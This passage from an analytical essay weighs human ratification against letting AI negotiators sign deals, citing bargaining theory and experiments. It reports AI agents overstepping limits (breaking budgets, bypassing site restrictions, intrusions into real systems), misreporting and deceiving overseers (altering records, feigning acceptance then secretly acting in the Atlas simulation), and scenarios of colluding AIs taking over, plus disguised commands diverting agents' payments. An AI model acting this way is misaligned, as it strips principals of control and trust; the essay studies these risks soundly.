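Suppose the surplus loses 0.1% of its value each day. A starts by offering B 9.96 of the 100 units. B can refuse, but its officials will need nine days to produce a counter-offer. A would then let B have at most 10.05, since refusing would delay A by only a day. But 10.05 units nine days from now are worth only 9.96 today, so B gains nothing by refusing.

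Being slow to answer weakens a negotiator, though it is easily confused with patience, which helps. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a seller who would accept £50,000 for her house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000, but a desperate buyer facing a very patient seller might pay £69,000. Muthoo notes that a union can make itself more patient by saving up a strike fund. A bloc whose officials read slowly isn't more patient in this sense, because it still loses from every day of delay. If it took nine times as long as its rival to answer, it would need to be nine times as patient to get half the surplus.

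The difference in speed between humans and AIs could be far greater. An official who takes ten minutes to review an offer is 600 times slower than an AI that answers in a second, and the formula would leave the official's side with about 0.2 units out of 100. I doubt anyone would do that badly, because hardly any government would give up a treaty's benefits to save ten minutes. Bargaining theory also can't predict who wins when delay matters so little. Binmore and colleagues show that if two players can only divide a dollar into whole cents, and waiting for one more offer reduces its value to them by less than 1%, any division can be a stable outcome.

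Human response times can also reveal private information, because people tend to answer quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) describes bargaining experiments in which buyers took longer to reject an offer when they were giving up more by rejecting it. A seller could use the delay to guess how much the buyer wanted the goods. Officials who review every offer would give the fast bloc's AI such clues repeatedly unless they always took the same time to answer.

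Our ratifying bloc avoids most of these problems because its officials see only the final text. The two AIs respond equally fast during the talks, and the 30-day wait then delays both blocs, whoever made the last offer. Response times matter again only if the officials reject the treaty and the talks reopen. At a loss of 0.1% a day, officials who reject 50 units must get at least 51.5 in the next treaty to make up for another 30-day wait. The fast bloc also loses from that wait, so it has a reason to make an offer the officials will accept the first time.

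### Giving an AI instructions it can't change

If the advantage comes from being unable to concede, an AI could have it without a human approving the treaty afterwards. The fast bloc's leaders could tell their AI to sign anything that gives them at least 60 units and refuse everything else. This would replace its full authority with a mandate, but it could still sign within the hour. Schelling thought agents were useful in this way if the principal couldn't easily change their instructions and the other side could see them.

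Speed makes it easier for leaders to put themselves out of reach. Schelling's board had to avoid meeting for months, while leaders whose AI will finish in an hour only have to be away that long. If the talks fail, however, the leaders can come back, lower their demand and start again, so a rival that expects this will wait for them.

Instructions can also help when they change what the agent wants. In 1987 the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd asked why a company's owners might reward a manager for sales as well as profits. Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is 30 above the cost of producing a unit when they sell nothing, and it falls by 1 with every unit that either sells. If both managers simply maximise profit, each firm sells 10 units and earns 100. If one owner also rewards sales in the right proportion, that owner's firm sells 15 units and earns 112.5, while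 the rival cuts back to 7.5 units and earns 56.25.

The rival's owner will do the same. Both firms then sell 12 units and earn 72, which leaves both owners worse off than if neither had done it. Two blocs that gave their AIs tough instructions could end up in a similar position, or a worse one if each AI insisted on 60 units out of 100.

Schelling argued that if absolute commitments were freely available, the first side to make a firm offer would win, because the other could only take it or leave it. One AI might commit only a fraction of a second before the other, and if both commit before hearing from each other, they are deadlocked. Muthoo similarly warns that governments that make incompatible promises to their voters may get no agreement, or a late and costly one. Binmore and colleagues cite a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which a larger penalty for breaking commitments does not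 necessarily make deadlock less likely.

None of this works if the other side can't see the instructions. In 1991 the economist Michael Katz showed that, in many situations, hiring an agent under a secret contract changes nothing. If the fast bloc's leaders say that their AI must refuse anything below 60, the ratifying bloc will suspect that they have privately told it to accept 50 if pressed, because they would want it to. A ratification requirement is more credible because a constitution is public and governments can't usually rewrite one overnight, whereas leaders could secretly replace an AI's instructions in seconds.

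Programs may be able to solve this problem by reading each other, which people can't do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by betraying the other. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching.

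Tennenholtz showed that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. Our blocs' AIs could therefore make their commitments visible, but they would still have to choose among these outcomes. An equal split would be stable, and so would a 60–40 split in either direction. If each bloc submits a program that accepts nothing less than 60, there will be no agreement, even though each program can read the other perfectly. Each bloc would also need proof that the program it had read was the one running, and that nobody could override it. Even a complete copy of a large neural network might not let the other side predict how it will behave.

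Fixed instructions can also rule out agreements that people would have approved. In Putnam's example, a legislature is divided over two possible treaties. Forty-five percent of members want the first and would reject the second, another 45% want the second and would reject the first, and the remaining 10% prefer the second but would accept either. Each treaty would therefore pass a yes-or-no vote with 55%. But if the members vote beforehand on which treaty their AI should seek, the second wins and the AI has to refuse the first. If the other side will sign only the first, the talks fail, even though a majority would have ratified it.

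## What markets and experiments show about speed and delegation

The arguments for and against slow approval have so far rested on theory, treaties and human negotiators. There is also some direct evidence about AI agents and very fast markets, although much of it comes from games involving coloured chips and fictional Mexican restaurants.

### Letting the AI make the move

Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play their chip-trading game in 81 groups of three. Each group played three times, using a different AI tool each time, in random order. The Advisor suggested a move, the Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the Delegate made the move itself. The same model ran all three tools, and players could ignore the tool on any turn.

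Afterwards the players said which tool they would choose for another game. Zhu and colleagues also compared each group's gain with the largest total gain its chips allowed.

| Tool available | Players who would choose it again | Group's gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 53.7% |
| Advisor | 107 | 54.3% |
| Coach | 37 | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 47 | 62.1% |

More than twice as many players wanted the Advisor as wanted the Delegate. Yet the Advisor barely helped, while the Delegate raised the group's gain by 8.4 percentage points. The evidence for that gain is modest. If the Delegate made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three tools. The figure for playing without AI also comes from 216 different people in an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay.

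The Advisor's suggestions were about as good as the Delegate's, but players often didn't use them. Players made 45% of their offers without asking the Advisor. When they did ask, they changed its suggestion 29% of the time, more often to a smaller trade than to a larger one. Zhu and colleagues point out that small, even swaps can build trust, which might be useful in a long relationship but can't be in a game of nine turns.

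The time limit also made human review harder. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took about ten of those to produce its advice. A player with the Advisor had to read, think and edit in the time left, while the Delegate acted without review. Officials with 30 days to read a treaty don't face that pressure, so part of the Advisor's poor performance may have little relevance to them.

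The players most relevant to a slow party are those who had the Delegate but never let it make an offer, about a third of the total. On average, each of them gained 21.8% of the group's maximum, compared with 20.1% for players who used the Delegate and 17.9% for people in the games without AI.

Perhaps the Delegate's larger and better trades improved everyone's options, including those of people who never used it. Trades that players proposed themselves created 16% more value in the Delegate games than in the Advisor games. An early version of the paper attributed about half of the Delegate's advantage to this effect, but the revised version makes a more cautious claim. After the same correction as before, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for non-delegators about 16% of the time. Non-delegators may also have been good at the game. The Advisor games had nearly as many accepted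 AI offers (158, compared with 160 in the Delegate games), but players who ignored the Advisor gained nothing from them.

Players who never delegated did not come out behind, as they should have if keeping control of every decision were a serious disadvantage. This is some evidence that people can compete among AI negotiators. But the rules protected these players. Everyone took turns, so nobody could close a deal while someone else was thinking, and when two players accepted the same offer, the computer picked one of them at random. The result therefore doesn't show whether slow parties get shut out. Giving the trade to whoever accepted first would have been a much better test of that.

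Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise they haven't tested, a "veto window" in which the AI acts and the user has a limited time to override it. This is close to ratification, except that the deal goes through if the user does nothing. A busy ministry might therefore approve most of its treaties without reviewing them.

### The first offer on the table

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' AI agents order meals or hire contractors from businesses' AI agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music, and gets no value from an order that is missing any one of them. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays.

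The agents strongly favored whichever offer came first. They chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but when hiring contractors it still chose that offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business gains a 10- to 30-fold advantage by replying first, and that speed therefore matters more than quality. Their test doesn't establish the second claim, because they don't report that the later offers were any better. If all three offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first.

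Another of their tests gives better evidence that haste is harmful. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with a longer list contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A shorter account, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), calls the set-up a useful starting point and says it isn't meant to be definitive. The habit may also be easy to fix, since a customer could tell the agent to collect three offers before paying.

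The ratifying bloc's AI can still be the first to make an offer, because its officials step in only at the end. If officials had to approve every offer, the bloc's offers would usually arrive last, and it could expect almost no business from agents like these. The simulation can't show how an agent would treat an offer that arrives quickly but takes another month to become binding, because payment in the simulation completes the deal at once.

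Businesses also have a reason to deceive agents that can pay without human approval. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put false claims or disguised commands in their descriptions, such as a fake emergency notice warning customers away from every rival restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the disguised commands often diverted every payment to the business that used them.

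### Value created, moved and lost

An AI can close a deal quickly and still bargain badly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents to find out how often they create value, hand it to the other side or waste it. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

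Liang and Xu penalized delay by shrinking the deal's value to each side every round, and they told both agents both sides' discount factors. A factor of 0.9 means a side loses 10% each round, and a factor of 0.4 means it loses 60%. They compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical solution in which both sides bargain perfectly. The table covers 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

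| Models | Average rounds | Share of possible value, ignoring delay | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Perfect bargainers | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The strongest models found much better contracts than the weakest, but they took longer, and the delay erased their entire advantage. Across all models, delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible value, depending on how patient the two sides were.

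That is less alarming than it looks for a bloc that adds 30 days to every agreement, because Liang and Xu chose how much value each delay removes and describe that choice as a stress test. If a treaty loses 0.1% of its value each day, as in the earlier example of alternating offers, a 30-day approval window reduces its value by about 3%. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% in one extra round, more than three times as much, although the round takes only seconds. Liang and Xu also left out human sign-off to see how the models bargain unaided.

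Delay also shifted value to the side that held out longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the value. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer instead, it got 52.3%. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini and earned $931 on average, compared with $680. A party that can wait may therefore do better than one that tries to finish quickly, even when both are AI models.

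Patience had a larger effect than skill. Buyers got 70.9% of the value when they were much more patient than the seller and 40.2% when they were much less patient. Bargaining theory predicts the same direction but far more extreme shares, about 91% and 13%. AI negotiators apparently respond to patience but settle closer to an even split than the theory predicts. Together, all the factors that Liang and Xu varied in this part of the study explain only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares.

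A principal can exploit this by misinforming its own AI. Among sellers that lost 30% of the value with each round, seven of the nine models earned the most when they were told the loss was only 10%. Results for buyers were mixed, and some models did better when they were told they were less patient than they were. But in the experiment, the other side received the same false figure and took it as fact. A rival government would be more suspicious, for the same reason that it would doubt a bloc's account of its AI's secret instructions.

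The choice of AI can matter as much as its instructions. When the best models from two companies bargained with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted 7–18% of the value. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the value on average as the seller. If a government's AI gives away that much, its leaders should probably be more concerned about the AI than about a 3% loss from waiting.

Nearly all the loss-making deals came from two older models that don't reason before they answer. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, took part in such deals 36% of the time, against its instructions. Most often the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A few lines of code could catch this error in well under a second, so it justifies checking deals but not taking 30 days to do so. An arms treaty is harder to check because nobody has a formula for what it is worth.

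### A market where microseconds decide

Stock exchanges are the clearest case of competition removing people from individual deals. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of financial trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and trading has become cheaper as a result. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade could not compete for the fastest ones.

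*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how much this competition for speed costs. Suppose a trader has an open offer to sell a share for £10.00 when public news makes it worth £10.02. The trader will try to cancel the offer, while other traders try to buy the share before the offer is cancelled. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if only by a millionth of a second.

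Ordinary market data doesn't show these races because it leaves out failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages, including those about failed orders, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange on 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day between trading firms, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5–10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it behind. Races made up 22% of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races and also had 87% of the losses, so the fast firms were mostly losing to each other.

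The average race was worth only about £2. The cost was about half a basis point when spread over the rest of trading, or £5 for every £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues don't think ordinary households need to worry about this when saving for retirement. But they estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year (range $2.3–8.4 billion). They also calculate that ending the races, for instance by switching to frequent batch auctions, would cut investors' cost of trading at short notice by 17%.

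How much a slow trader loses depends largely on how often it races. A firm that makes its living from these trades can't be even ten microseconds late, while a pension fund that takes all afternoon to decide pays a few pounds more. A government that signs a handful of treaties a year is like the pension fund in that it rarely races, but far more is at stake in each treaty.

Slow traders also lose money because they have already made binding offers and can't withdraw them in time when conditions change. A bloc that must ratify a treaty before being bound doesn't face this risk. If only one side requires ratification, the faster bloc may be bound by an outdated offer while the ratifying bloc can wait before accepting or rejecting it. The trading races are therefore weak evidence for giving an AI full authority, and better evidence that a party should be careful about binding itself before the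 other side does.

### Committing a group in advance

Before today's AI agents existed, researchers were already testing whether people cooperate better when programs act for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments, many of which use a collective-risk game. In a typical version, six players start with $40 each and decide in each of ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund reaches $120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, they probably lose everything.

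In a game where players pay toward a shared target, each would like the others to pay. Groups reached the target significantly more often when the players let a program play for them, whether they wrote its rules themselves or picked one ready-made. In other experiments, people bargained more fairly when they had to program an agent in advance than when they played themselves.

Han and colleagues attribute this to commitment. Someone who sees the others pay very little in the first round may stop paying out of anger, while a program continues as planned. In a version where players could revise their programs during the game, they still aimed for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people who played for themselves.

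In effect, these programs had mandates, and the group benefited because the programs stuck to them. Officials who vote after a negotiation could bring the anger back, for example by rejecting a good treaty because the other side behaved badly during the talks. But the players who could revise their programs kept some control without ruining the result, so a right to intervene need not undo the benefit.

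Delegation had drawbacks too. Some players in the collective-risk games ended up with far more than others, and most said afterwards that they would prefer to play for themselves. In separate experiments, people were more likely to cheat when an agent could do it for them, especially when they didn't have to ask for the cheating openly. Agents built on language models tended to go along with dishonest requests. A bloc's leaders could likewise give their AI negotiator a target it can reach only by misleading the other side, and avoid asking how it did so.

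### From thousands of deals to one

Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the top models of different companies, and only three ended in a deal that lost money for one side. A supermarket chain that negotiates with thousands of suppliers would hardly notice, because it can judge its AI by the average result. But when a few large powers are agreeing on something irreversible, such as a value handshake, a government would be alarmed by one chance in 480 of permanently accepting something worse than no deal. A treaty is also much harder to get right than a contract with two numbers in it.

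The effect of patience is the most likely to carry over. Theory and experiment agree on its direction, and the reasoning applies to two superpowers as well as to two companies. The exact shares depend on the model and on a cost of delay that the experimenters invented, so they won't carry over.

Committing in advance could also help a few powers avoid a shared disaster, since each would prefer that the others make the sacrifices, as in the collective-risk game. In the laboratory, however, the experimenters made sure that every program ran as written, whereas rival blocs would have to prove to each other that their programs would do so.

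Prizes for speed should matter much less in negotiations between blocs than on an exchange. An exchange rewards the first arrival because of the way it processes messages, and there are enough races in a day to justify laying a new cable. Two blocs that need each other's signature aren't competing to arrive first. If they are competing for a deal with a third party, the first offer might still have some advantage. But a state that is deciding who may use its only strait would presumably tell its AI to wait for a second offer. The wait before its own offer binds could still hurt the ratifying bloc, but none of these experiments included such a wait.

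The results of the chip players who did well without delegating are the hardest to interpret. A rival's AI might propose trades that also benefit a slower bloc, whatever the size of the blocs. But the slower bloc, which ratifies its deals, already has its own AI looking for such trades, so it has less to gain from a rival's. The chip players also had little at stake, with an average bonus of $4.50, and none of them could use their winnings to take other players' chips by force.

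## Whether human approval protects the principal, and what giving it up risks

A bloc that waits 30 days for its officials to approve a deal loses some of the deal's value, but letting its AI sign at once risks agency loss, because the AI might accept terms that the bloc's leaders would have refused. Leaders can compare these losses with a short calculation, although they will have to guess some of the numbers.

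### When speed is worth the risk

Let *G* be what a bloc gains by dropping approval, Δ*p* the amount by which this raises the chance of a bad deal, and *C* what a bad deal costs. The bloc should drop approval only if

*G* > Δ*p* × *C*.

Suppose the two blocs are negotiating an irreversible merger of their AIs. The ratifying bloc would gain 2% of everything it has at stake by signing at once, and would lose 60% in a bad merger. The gain equals the expected loss when Δ*p* is 2/60, or about 3.3%. If dropping approval would add more than one bad merger per 30 signed, the bloc should wait for approval.

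The 2% is invented, but it falls between the losses in the earlier examples. A treaty that loses 0.1% of its value a day loses about 3% in 30 days, and a bloc whose odds slip from 50% to 45% in Forethought's race loses slightly less than 1%. But a bloc that is far behind, whose odds slip from 10% to 5%, loses about 39% of what it would have had, which raises the break-even chance of error to about 64%. Such a bloc might reasonably let its AI sign even if it expected the AI to be wrong half the time.

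This version of the rule treats losing 60% as 30 times as bad as losing 2%, but most governments would consider it even worse than that. With the logarithmic utility from Forethought's example, the break-even chance for the merger falls from 3.3% to about 2.2%.

The answer also changes if the bloc can cancel the deal. Suppose the bloc would lose 4% of the stake by living under a bad agreement for a while and then cancelling it. The break-even chance of error is then 50%, so the bloc could let almost any competent AI sign. If it would lose less than 2%, the bloc should sign at once, however often its AI makes mistakes.

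A right to cancel is only useful if it works when the bloc needs it. Under the table's assumptions, the bloc loses 4% from a bad deal it manages to cancel and 60% from one it doesn't.

| Chance that cancelling works | Average cost of a bad deal | Break-even added chance of a bad deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 32% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 21% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 44% |
| 100% | 4% | 50% |

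If the right to cancel fails even one time in ten, the chance of error that the bloc can accept falls by more than half. The right to cancel may not work at all after a value handshake.

Δ*p* is smaller than the AI's error rate because officials don't catch every bad merger. Suppose the AI would agree to a bad merger 5% of the time. If officials would catch half of those, dropping approval adds only 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the bloc should sign at once, but it should wait if officials would catch them all. If officials catch fewer than one bad merger in 30, approval isn't worth a 2% delay even if every merger is bad.

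### How often AI negotiators break their limits

Nobody has measured the error rate of an AI that negotiates treaties, but researchers have measured errors in shopping. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and a copy of itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers were instructed to reject any price above their budget, and sellers to reject any price below cost.

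| Model | Exceeded its budget as a buyer | Sold below cost as a seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Six of the nine buyers broke their budgets at average rates below 3.3%, but these averages understate how often they broke tight budgets. The experiment used five budgets, and no model broke the two highest, which were at or above the retail price. If the averages weight each budget equally, the rates for the three lower budgets were five-thirds of those in the table, or about 5% for o4-mini, 4.6% for o3 and 3.6% for GPT-4.1.

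The lowest budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so no price was acceptable to both sides and the agents should have walked away. But Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of these cases, and o4-mini occasionally did too, though it never did at any other budget. A bloc whose AI has a firm mandate should therefore worry most about talks in which no acceptable deal exists.

Skill at bargaining didn't guarantee that a model would stay within its budget either. The best bargainer overall, o3, exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

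Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from the same research. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally sold for $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, doesn't think people are ready to delegate such decisions and suggests using AI shopping agents only to search for information.

A payment system could have blocked that purchase without a human. But some of the bad deals stayed within the budget. When the buyer's budget was above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than that price. Often the seller had asked about the budget early on, and the buyer had revealed it despite an instruction to avoid doing so. The seller then asked for a price close to it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't make this mistake.

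A program that checks only the budget would approve all of these purchases, while a person would probably notice a price above the one on the label. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. If an AI treaty negotiator behaved the same way, it would tend to use more of a generous mandate than it needed to.

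Other losses are very hard to notice, even for a careful person. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 would have as the seller. Each sale could look reasonable by itself. To object, an official would have to know what a better negotiator could have achieved.

### Restrictions and newer models

All nine of those models are now old. Newer evidence about whether AI agents respect limits comes from settings other than bargaining. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to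 run commands on a server.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A negotiator could get around a mandate in much the same way. If its leaders let it spend up to $1 million per agreement, for example, it might split a $3 million purchase into three agreements. Each would keep to the wording of the limit and pass an automatic check, but a person who saw all three would probably object.

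Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. An AI negotiator with the first fault might sign a binding treaty while believing it was in an exercise.

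These incidents don't give a usable error rate. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate more than 2,000 times lower, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything.

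The ratifying bloc could try to measure its own AI's error rate in practice negotiations. An AI that agrees to a bad merger 3.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 90 practice mergers without a mistake. The bloc's leaders would therefore want at least 90 error-free runs before they dropped human approval, and those runs would have to resemble the real talks. A rival's AI searching for weaknesses might find some that the practice partner didn't.

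Practice also lets everyone start again after a mistake. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents through August 2026. They conclude that the evidence for agents' growing power to act is better than the evidence that agents can recover from errors or stay within their authority, and that researchers have sometimes tested these safeguards only in settings they can reset. They recommend giving an agent more power only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. By that standard, an irreversible merger would be one of the last decisions to delegate.

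### What the approvers know

Officials can catch a bad deal only if they understand what they are approving. In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the right to approve major decisions doesn't save people. By 2028 the American AI, Agent-5, still needs permission for such decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It has also secretly agreed with its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, that they will support each other's interests against the humans.

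In 2029 the two governments agree to end an arms race. The central term, proposed by the AIs, is that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Officially, it is meant to want both countries to flourish, but it combines the distorted goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The replacement happens in stages so that neither side has to trust the other. If one side broke the deal when 30% of its computers were already running Consensus-1, it would have to fight those machines as well as everything the other side has. Hiding a few data centres wouldn't help for long, because its own Consensus-1 machines would be bound to hunt them down.

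Replacing the chips in stages is a clever way to stop one government from cheating the other. It protects neither government if both AIs pursue the same bad deal, because each stage makes that deal harder to stop. Inspectors can confirm that the new chips are running Consensus-1, but they can't confirm what its goals are.

The officials in this story catch nothing, so the AIs will betray their governments with or without approval. Dropping approval would therefore add no risk, and under the break-even rule each government might as well let its AI sign at once. A low Δ*p* can mean that the AI is trustworthy or that the officials are useless, and leaders should find out which before they drop approval.

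In the later scenario by the AI Futures Project, Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of outer space, while Deep-2 and Agent-4 hide it from their host governments. The White House keeps it secret from everyone outside the highest levels of government. China's leaders and several others learn that their AIs have betrayed them only when a US-led coalition overthrows them.

Even the White House approves the deal under pressure, because Deep-2 and Agent-4 have threatened to use conventional and biological weapons. They ask for more than their strength would justify because they know Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths. A month earlier, they had estimated their chance of taking over at only 10%. If we treat that as the chance of losing everything in a fight and use the logarithmic formula from Forethought's example, fighting would be worth as much to the American side as a guaranteed 40%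 of space, but that side accepts 25%.

That calculation leaves out the people who would die even if the humans won, and avoiding those deaths might well justify the deal. But it still shows why officials need to know the other side's chances of winning as well as the terms. An AI may be unable to tell them those chances even if it conceals nothing.

Both scenarios are illustrations, but there is some evidence that current models can mislead the people who supervise them. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes agents that acted against their instructions, for example by altering records, hiding a code change or coaching a human who was acting on their behalf. A negotiator that coached its approvers could make 30 days of review almost useless.

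People also need the AI to obey when they refuse approval. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude played Atlas, an office assistant that discovered conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming Claude model. Atlas wrote to a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas said it respected his decision, then secretly kept pursuing the matter. Its instructions to do the right thing even when that was hard may have encouraged this.

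A bloc can protect itself against this by giving its AI no means of signing. If a treaty binds only when a minister signs it in person, an AI that ignores a refusal can still scheme but can't complete the deal. This is safer than the "veto window" from the chip-trading study, where the deal goes through unless a person stops it in time.

### Approvers with too much to read

People who must constantly approve things tend to stop checking them. In a 2006 review of studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right to ignore them. But a doctor who keeps dismissing irrelevant warnings may also dismiss one that matters.

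People scrutinize long legal texts even less. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Officials would read more, since reading treaties is their job. There seem to be no comparable figures for people who approve AI-negotiated deals.

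The number of deals could overwhelm even conscientious officials. If a bloc's AI settles one agreement an hour, 720 will arrive during a 30-day window. Suppose officials can study 20 of them properly and have to approve the rest without proper study. If the bad agreements are spread evenly, officials will catch fewer than 3% of the bad ones, which is less than the one in 30 needed to justify even a 2% delay.

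The officials can do much better by choosing which agreements to study. If only five of the 720 are irreversible, they can read all five and still have time for 15 others. The other 700 can go through under mandates, provided that the bloc can cancel, with little loss, any that turn out badly. The AI must not decide which agreements count as irreversible, because a misaligned AI would classify the worst one as reversible.

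Thirty days may also be too short to review a difficult treaty. The evaluation group METR is investigating Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, and its initial agreement with the company gives it eight weeks, with an option to extend. Its investigators can read transcripts of incidents that have already happened, while people reviewing a treaty would have to predict its worst effects.

An AI can deliberately make a text harder to review. In the scenario *AI 2027*, when staff at the company OpenBrain ask the AI Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The safety researchers become suspicious, but their urgent memos join a large pile of others. A bloc could refuse any treaty that its officials can't follow, but it would then lose some good treaties.

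Approval can also come too late to give much protection. In the same story, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 while people can still switch it off. A year later, people still have their formal powers, but their governments and economies depend on Agent-4's successor. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof that someone is in control. The European Parliament's vote on bank data was a milder case, because the agreement was already in use by the time Parliament could reject it.

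### When people refuse good deals

Delay is the only drawback of approval considered so far, but officials might also refuse a deal that they should have accepted. Suppose a good merger would add 20% to the ratifying bloc's stake and its officials wrongly refuse one good merger in ten. These refusals lose the bloc another 2% on average, so dropping approval is now worth about 4% and the break-even chance of error doubles to 6.7%.

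Dai raised a broader version of this worry in an exchange with Christiano about strategy-stealing, the idea that people can match any strategy a rival AI uses. Dai argues that people make all kinds of mistakes about how to get what they really want. An AI that defers to them will carry out those mistakes, while one that understood their real goals and planned for itself would do much better, especially when rival AIs are ready to exploit human errors. Dai therefore sees a fundamental tension between respecting users' short-term wishes and staying competitive over the long term.

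Christiano answered that an AI can defer to its user while following broad instructions. The user might ask it to make money and keep that money under the user's control, rather than to start a car company because car companies are supposed to be profitable. Better still, the user might ask it to gain influence that the user can put to any purpose later. Even an AI that knew nothing about its user's goals could gather resources that are useful for many goals, and then ask what the user wants.

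Dai suspected that this answer relied on two meanings of "short-term preferences". Christiano seemed to mean narrow wishes that a person could check when he argued that his AI would be safe, but something as broad as gaining influence when he argued that it could compete. Christiano replied that he meant what people would want on reflection, and that the AI would learn the value of resources from an even smarter system with all the knowledge its rivals had.

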